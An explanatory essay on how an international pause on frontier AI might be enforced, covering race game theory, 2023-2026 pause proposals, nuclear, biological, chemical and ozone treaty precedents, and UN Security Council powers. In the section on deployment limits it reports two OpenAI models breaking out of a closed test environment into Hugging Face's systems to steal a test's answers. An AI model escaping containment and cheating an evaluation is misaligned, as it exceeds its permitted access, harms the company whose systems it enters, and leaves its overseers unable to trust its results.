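# How an international pause on frontier AI could be enforced: the United Nations, treaties and national licensing

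## What would a pause have to stop, and would it be enough for one country to stop?

In an international pause on frontier AI, several countries would stop developing AI models beyond a stated limit, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions were met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Supporters of a pause fear that developers will lose control of such systems, or that people will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, before anyone has learned to make them safe. Opponents reply that a pause would delay large benefits in medicine and science and give an advantage to any country that ignored it. No institution can yet make every leading developer stop at once. Proposals for enforcing a pause include strengthening the United Nations, creating a dedicated treaty, requiring national licences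 for AI developers and negotiating a deal between the United States and China.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI starts with specialised chips. A few firms, above all Nvidia, design them to do the arithmetic of machine learning quickly, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. Cloud companies and AI laboratories install the chips in data centres, which use so much electricity that the industry measures their size in gigawatts. Compute is the usual word for the resulting processing power. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. At that rate it doubles about every six months.

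A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a single model. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text, code and images well. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model with wide knowledge that does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on human judgements and tasks with checkable answers turns it into an assistant, or an agent that can work for hours without supervision.

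Researchers also look for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute, and test each idea in smaller experiments before starting a large training run. AI systems now do much of this work. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. At the extreme, an AI system would design and train its own successor without people, which is called recursive self-improvement.

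A pause could act at any of these points, but chips and data centres are the easiest to see. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an investor's blog post, proposes that the United States and China cap the gigawatts of new data centres they build, because self-improving AI would need huge additions of capacity. The measure is crude because the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research, so a cap on chips restricts all three, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

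A limit on large training runs is narrower and leaves existing models in use. Treaty drafters like compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule applies, because they require only a count of operations. But as algorithms improve, training a model to a given level of ability takes fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less restrictive over time. Further training can also improve a finished model considerably with much less compute than the original run took. Any well-equipped group could do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

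Research is the hardest part to stop because much of it consists of ideas, code and small experiments. If large training runs stop while research and chip production continue, a developer ends the pause with better methods and more compute than it had at the start, and can then advance very quickly.

### Pause, pacing, ban and limits on release

A pause temporarily halts development past a limit. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a small example of pacing from November 2026. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

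A permanent ban would have no end date and no conditions for lifting it, and few prominent proposals go that far. An October 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatories, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, so it is effectively an open-ended pause.

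Limits on deployment govern who may use a finished model, but they do not prevent a laboratory from training a successor. The US government imposed several in the summer of 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Amadori, a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that only global restrictions on development would address the gravest risks. An incident in July 2026 supports part of this argument. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A limit on deployment would not have applied to one of the two, a research prototype that OpenAI never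 meant to release.

### The race as a game between two countries

Suppose that two equally advanced countries, A and B, must each choose to stop or to race. If both stop, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would strike both countries alike. The risk is 15 per cent when one country races and 20 per cent when both do, assuming that a single careless developer creates most of the danger. These values are illustrative, and the outcome depends on how bad each government thinks the catastrophe would be. The table shows A's scores, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

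| Choices | A's score if a catastrophe costs 40 | A's score if a catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B stops | 4 | −5 |
| A stops, B races | −16 | −25 |
| Both race | −8 | −20 |

At a cost of 40, A does better by racing if B stops (4 rather than 0) and also if B races (−8 rather than −16). The same is true for B. So both race and get −8, though each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as one, assuming that governments value relative capability above absolute safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes companies the same way.

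At a cost of 100, a country now does better to stop if its rival stops (0, against −5 for racing), but it still does better to race if its rival races (−20, against −25 for stopping). With these numbers, each side prefers to stop if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Above a cost of 200, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither side needs a treaty to make it stop.

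The effect of verification, the means by which the parties check on one another, differs between the two columns. Where the loss from catastrophe is 100, reliable information is nearly enough, because it makes each side more than 50 per cent confident that the other will stop. Penalties help by lowering that threshold, and an expected penalty of 5 for racing lowers it to zero. Where the loss is 40, information alone achieves nothing, since a country that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing, so cheating must be penalised. An expected penalty above 4 (for instance, sanctions worth 10 and a better than 40 per cent chance of discovery) makes a joint stop stable, and one above 8 makes stopping the best choice in every case.

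The rival can also penalise cheating by resuming its own programme. If B discovers A's breakout, a dash for the forbidden capability, early enough to do this, A's payoff is −8 instead of 4. A can therefore expect to lose by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is above one in three. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on this mechanism when it argues that verification stabilises an agreement by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

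In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a richer model than the table above, and the 15 per cent risk comes from it. They find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. It weakens when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither side is certain that superintelligence is possible. The model also covers a case that the table leaves out because it treats the states as equals, in which the leader stops for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races on to take advantage. They think the room for a joint moratorium is small at present but growing, and cite open letters and polls as evidence that people take the danger more seriously. That is thin evidence of what the governments in Washington and Beijing believe, and they are the ones that would have to agree to stop.

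### How long one country could stop alone

A country with a lead can pause for a while and still be ahead. *America First*, a newsletter essay, assumes that only the United States can produce a frontier model and considers whether it could therefore set the pace of progress alone. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute. In Gan's model of how long a leader could pause, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has fewer of them left to learn from as the gap closes. After that the follower goes ahead. Some domestic rules that make the leader's programme safer raise the risk for the world, because they let the follower catch up when the technology is at its most dangerous.

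These figures describe a scenario, and Gan takes several of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't measure the actual gap between American and Chinese laboratories. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact number of months. Goldstein warns that the American lead rests mainly on access to compute, which China is determined to match, and in Gan's model a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A single country could probably risk a short halt to deal with a specific danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in. A pause of several years would require the other capable countries to join.

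According to Gan, even a joint pause weakens over time because chips keep accumulating. A country that cheats in the second year has far more compute than it had in the first, so it needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's worked example, voluntary cooperation lasts just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. Limiting new data centres as well should slow the weakening, but at a much greater economic cost.

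### What the calls of 2023 to 2026 asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If that failed, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter gathered more than 27,000 signatures in six weeks, but it did not specify who would verify the pause, and the laboratories did not stop.

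In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised research on the systems that would make this possible. It judged that a halt by one laboratory would only change who was in front. OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, wanting democratic governments to set the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Goldstein complained that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, without which a global pause is out of reach. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejected the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI.

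"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published by more than 1,100 laboratory employees on 28 July 2026, asked only that Washington support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its request was more modest than many headlines implied. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories a day later and quotes a tally in which signatories made up about a tenth of Anthropic's staff but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, objected that the statement understates the danger and that security measures would be futile against machines that improve themselves.

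By September the tone had hardened. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately.

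Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can confirm its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
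3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

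The November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is blunter and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, Amodei says, it would stop. Amodei still wants the law to require a slower pace. Calling a pause undesirable is hard to reconcile with the June statement, which called the option of a temporary pause good for the world. The two are compatible only if the option is worth having but it is too early to use it.

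Amodei's argument depends heavily on the claim that careful building makes the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's own pursuit of the lead pushes others to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the September plan leaves the industry to regulate itself on terms that suit Anthropic, and that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model are in the banks only because governments require it. Neither objection shows that a full pause is feasible. But if Amodei is wrong about safety, the difficulty of a pause is a reason to work on enforcing one, not to assume that a slower pace is enough.

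### Four tests for any way of enforcing a pause

A pause would have to cover every capable developer, because any developer left out could keep racing alone. Most frontier developers are private companies, so an agreement between governments would also need domestic laws that bind those companies. One country's law may not bind its foreign rivals.

Whoever verifies a pause must be able to raise each side's confidence that the other has stopped, and must not depend on the party under inspection. Karpf's worry about evaluators who rely on the company for pay and access would apply equally to inspectors whom a government could expel at will.

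Punishing a country that breaks the pause may be difficult, because sanctions also cost the countries that impose them and a powerful offender may be able to block them. If nobody will impose other penalties, the only one left is for the other parties to resume development. That threat deters cheating, but carrying it out would end the pause.

An institution enforcing a pause must discover a breach, reach a decision and respond before the cheat gains a decisive lead. In Gan's example, cooperation breaks down once a cheat can gain that lead in less than about seven months, so an institution that took a year to establish a breach would fail even if everyone obeyed its rulings.

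## Have states ever jointly held back a technology?

Governments have tried several times to jointly give up a dangerous technology, or at least to stop it from spreading. The five attempts below differ in whom they bound, who checked compliance and who could punish violations. One never took effect, and another ended production of almost all the chemicals it covered.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

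In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it expected other countries to build them eventually. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, head of a federal power company, led a study of how to prevent this. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police separate national programmes, because reactors and bombs depend on the same materials. According to Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, they proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The Authority would also do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a body devoted only to enforcement would have known too little to recognise new threats.

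The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, but Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added them. He wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain" (quoted by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office). Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block a decision, and a simple majority would decide instead (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). The United States would give up its bombs last, once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

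The terms looked one-sided to Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to hand over its uranium and admit foreign officials while the Americans still had their bombs. It would also have had to give up its veto in an organisation where most members sided with Washington. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that Moscow did make concessions on inspection. After the Americans complained that the Soviet proposals included no controls, Stalin approved permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946, but placed them within the Security Council system, where the veto applied. The UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet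 veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the programme and knew that President Truman would not give up the American bombs either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

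Baruch had a good reason to oppose the veto, since a great power that can block its own punishment has little to fear. But a great power can also refuse to join, and his proposal to abolish the veto gave Moscow another reason to refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would raise the same objection to an AI pause that froze countries' current positions.

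### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, but they promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

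The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking, which it calls safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors compare a plant's books with the state's reports, then count and weigh the items and measure their radiation to confirm that the material is there. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Inspectors also collect dust from surfaces, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that a state has not declared. More than 275 inspectors cover over 1,300 sites.

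The agency's threshold for concern is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month (IAEA, 2025). NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that such values are about eight times too high, so a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the threshold.

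The IAEA cannot punish a country itself, but its board of 35 states can declare a country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Inspection is voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers, and they choose which civilian sites to offer. These five include the United States and China, whose AI laboratories a pause would have to reach first.

#### Iraq

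Iraq was a member in good standing of the International Atomic Energy Agency while it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main research centre, but they checked only declared material in declared buildings and missed the rest. They found and dismantled the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) note that the largest changes to safeguards came after that year. These included the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

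Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and later searches found no such programme either. The inspectors had reached the right conclusion, but the United States, the government that most needed convincing, did not accept it.

#### North Korea

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. Within months, samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused the inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and in 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years and then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002,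 declared its withdrawal a month later and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating quickly, but years of sanctions have not reversed its nuclear programme. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, diplomats dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons from the draft outcome, apparently because Russia objected, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The conference still ended without agreement, the third in a row to fail.

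#### Iran

Iran concealed enrichment work until an exile group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

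On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. The agency's head said Iran's stock could allow it to build as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

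After the first attack, Iran still admitted inspectors to sites that had not been bombed, according to a March 2026 statement by the IAEA (2026). Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since reached only the Bushehr power station. In February, satellite images had shown the agency regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what was inside. The agency doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the first attack, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

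By mid-November 2026 the stock had gone unverified for 17 months, although the goal was to verify it within one. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not continue under threat of attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

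The bombing wrecked much of Iran's enrichment capacity, but as a result the rest of the world lost most of its knowledge of what Iran still has. Iran has complained that others could misuse information about its sites. A government that had to list its data centres for inspectors could similarly fear that its enemies would use the list to choose targets.

The system's record is better outside these three cases. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty. The treaty and its inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because American security guarantees to allies such as Japan and West Germany also reduced the demand for bombs.

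### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for use as weapons. It took effect in 1975 and binds almost every state, but it created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any investigation of itself.

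The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. From about 1973 it built a secret programme under a civilian cover organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists believed them. The West learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

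The Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, broke the ban for as long as both it and the treaty existed, and it faced no formal penalty. Whistleblowers exposed the violations, which the treaty had no means to do. Members negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and could expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. American AI companies could raise the same two objections to inspections.

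Even so, most members appear to have kept the ban. An unverified promise to give up a weapon is much easier to keep when the weapon seems to be worth little. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military thought them unreliable and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added the checks that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. It has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and the plants that made them, and must destroy both while inspectors watch. They also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals with military uses, and the OPCW inspects a selection of these every year. The rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses, so the fertiliser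 and plastics industries can keep operating.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, at very short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This makes it harder to block than a Security Council investigation, which a single permanent member can veto. However, no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory demand, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

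The OPCW has confirmed that states destroyed all their declared stockpiles, which held more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Some undeclared stocks may remain. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared weapons, a nerve agent of Soviet design poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

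The system's hardest test was Syria, whose government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and within five weeks it had agreed a plan with Russia to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, Syria had applied to join the convention and the Security Council had endorsed the plan. About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country or were destroyed by the following summer. But Syria had kept some back, and investigators found that its forces used sarin and chlorine in later attacks. When a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria in 2017, Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal. OPCW members then voted to let their own organisation name the culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a modest punishment but one that no single country could block. After President Bashar al-Assad fell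 in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back to look for what remained.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success of the five, and it dealt with a commercial product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Members agreed to cut production in stages. They could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund, since grown to several billion dollars, paid to convert their factories. Every country eventually joined.

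The members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The decision binds all members without a new treaty, and they used this procedure repeatedly as the science improved. A compute threshold would need a similar procedure because better algorithms weaken it over time.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and air measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another group used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. China closed illegal factories, and emissions fell back. The cheating had lasted about six years before anyone reported it, but the ozone layer changes slowly enough that this delay was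 tolerable. When Russia and other former Soviet states missed their deadlines in the 1990s, they received money to close factories and faced limits on their trade in the chemicals.

The 2022 scientific assessment found that parties to the Montreal Protocol had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

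### How far the comparison with AI holds

The cases differ from one another, and from AI, in five features that made restraint easier or harder.

| Technology | How visible it is | Civilian use | Who can build it | Substitutes | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large plants and radioactive traces | Power and medicine | States | None of equal force | Slowly, because the material is scarce |
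| Biological weapons | Ordinary-looking laboratories | Vaccines and research | States, perhaps small groups | Other weapons | Easily, because germs multiply |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical plants | Many ingredients have industrial uses | States and some armed groups | Other weapons | Fairly easily, with common equipment |
| CFCs | Factories, and gas in the air | Cooling, foams and sprays | Chemical companies | Replacement chemicals | Fairly easily |
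| Frontier AI | Data centres, but hardly any trace of research | Almost every industry | A few companies, with others close behind | Existing models, for many uses | Instantly, once the parameters leak |

AI training is closest in visibility to the nuclear case. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But chips emit no radiation, so inspectors can't take anything like a dust sample to find out what a data centre did last month. Work on better algorithms leaves even fewer traces and is more like the biological case. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need specific, unevenly distributed materials. AI methods change from year to year, so the list of things to inspect would change too.

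Civilian use is a bigger obstacle. The three weapons treaties removed only the military product and let industry continue. A pause on frontier AI would stop the civilian product too, because the same model can write software for a hospital and help an attacker break into one. Only the Montreal Protocol took a widely sold product off the market, and chemical makers could offer a replacement. Today's AI models could serve as a partial replacement for more advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let people keep using them, which could satisfy many customers but would not satisfy a government that wants a decisive lead over its rival.

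The leading powers did not give up a technology they still thought would decide their security in any of the five cases. They abandoned biological and chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, and the NPT mainly restrained other countries. The failure of the Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent if Washington and Beijing come to see frontier AI as the new decisive weapon, but the later treaties become more relevant if they see it mainly as a danger to themselves.

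The small number of AI developers makes a pause easier to enforce for now. Most of them are companies, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a third country did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though three nuclear-armed states never joined and one state left, but an AI pause might not survive a single holdout or defector if that developer could go on to build a superintelligence.

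The technologies that states have restrained before offer no good parallel for how easily AI models can be copied. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model's parameters can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Secrecy offers limited protection. Ord, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, argues that even security as tight as that of the wartime bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated, would leave rival AI teams close behind. Inspectors have watched states burn nerve agent, but they could not confirm that a state had deleted every copy of a model. A pause avoids part of this problem because it is meant to stop new models and can leave existing ones alone.

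Detecting and stopping violations quickly may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a developer that broke a pause might gain a decisive lead within months. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years, and the Chinese CFC factories for about six. The major powers acted within weeks over Syria in 2013, but they did so under an open threat of force and after a massacre seen around the world, whereas a secret training run would not be publicly visible.

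### Scholars on the nuclear comparison

Many scholars think the nuclear analogy is misleading. Hatz cites Klyman and Piliero, who stress that AI is a general-purpose technology in which private actors do much of the work, and Stewart, who argues that software is hard to detect. Others add that no event has yet united governments about the danger of AI the way the bombing of Hiroshima united them about nuclear weapons. These differences also count against proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, which has a mixed enforcement record itself.

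Other scholars find the history useful. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than nuclear problems that inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive, and suggest that a shock from a new technology can briefly make radical agreements possible. Hatz also values the comparison, arguing that even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI teaches something.

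That defence justifies studying the Baruch Plan, but it gives no reason to expect a better result. Hatz also selected only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, leaving out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case, so readers cannot tell from the review how common outright scepticism is.

Few of the critics or defenders want to copy a nuclear institution whole, so they disagree less than they seem to. The larger uncertainty is political. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and each saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

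## What can the United Nations do with the powers it has?

The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto anything the United Nations might order, including enforcement of a pause, and most of the leading AI laboratories are in the first two. Bernard Baruch tried to remove the veto from decisions on atomic energy in 1946, but failed. If none of the five countries objected, however, the UN Charter would give the organisation strong powers.

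### Who can recommend and who can order

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost any subject and recommend what states should do but cannot order them to do it. The Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten that the Assembly elects for two years, can give such orders. Article 25 of the Charter obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. That duty overrides other treaties under Article 103, so if the Council banned chip sales to an offender, a government could not cite a trade agreement as a reason to continue them.

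The Council's power to coerce comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order states to cut trade, transport or communications with the offender. If it thinks such sanctions inadequate, it can turn to force. The UN has no army, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to use force.

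| Step | Charter article | Votes needed | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly recommendation | 10 to 14 | Two-thirds on important questions, otherwise a majority | Not binding |
| Putting a subject on the Council's agenda | 27 | Nine of 15, no veto | None |
| Finding a threat to the peace | 39 | Nine of 15, and no permanent member against | Allows the Council to use Articles 41 and 42 |
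| Sanctions | 41 | The same | Binding on all members |
| Force | 42 | The same | Permits states to fight, but in practice compels none to |

An abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without supporting it.

The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Council has used the term broadly, applying it to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has barely worked out how AI fits Article 39. The Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, and AI often obscures both. A training run that has not yet hurt anyone is an even harder case, because the Council would be acting on a forecast. It has acted on a forecast before, in response to the risk that terrorists would acquire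 weapons they did not yet have.

### Resolution 1540 as a model for national AI laws

In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb, confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. The main weapons treaties bound governments and did little about private sellers. On 28 April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, secure the materials for them, and control exports. States report to a committee of the Council's members, which has a small group of experts to help it.

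No state had to sign or ratify anything. India and Pakistan complained that fifteen governments were making law for the whole world, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour.

A resolution on AI could have the same structure. The Council would find that unlicensed frontier training threatens the peace. It would then order every state to forbid training above a compute threshold without a licence, to register large data centres and to report on both. To halt such training completely, it would tell states to issue no licences.

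The drafters would have to decide how such a halt ends. If the resolution had no end date, lifting it would take a new resolution, which a single permanent member could veto to keep the pause in place. If it expired after a year unless the Council renewed it, a single permanent member could end the pause by vetoing the renewal.

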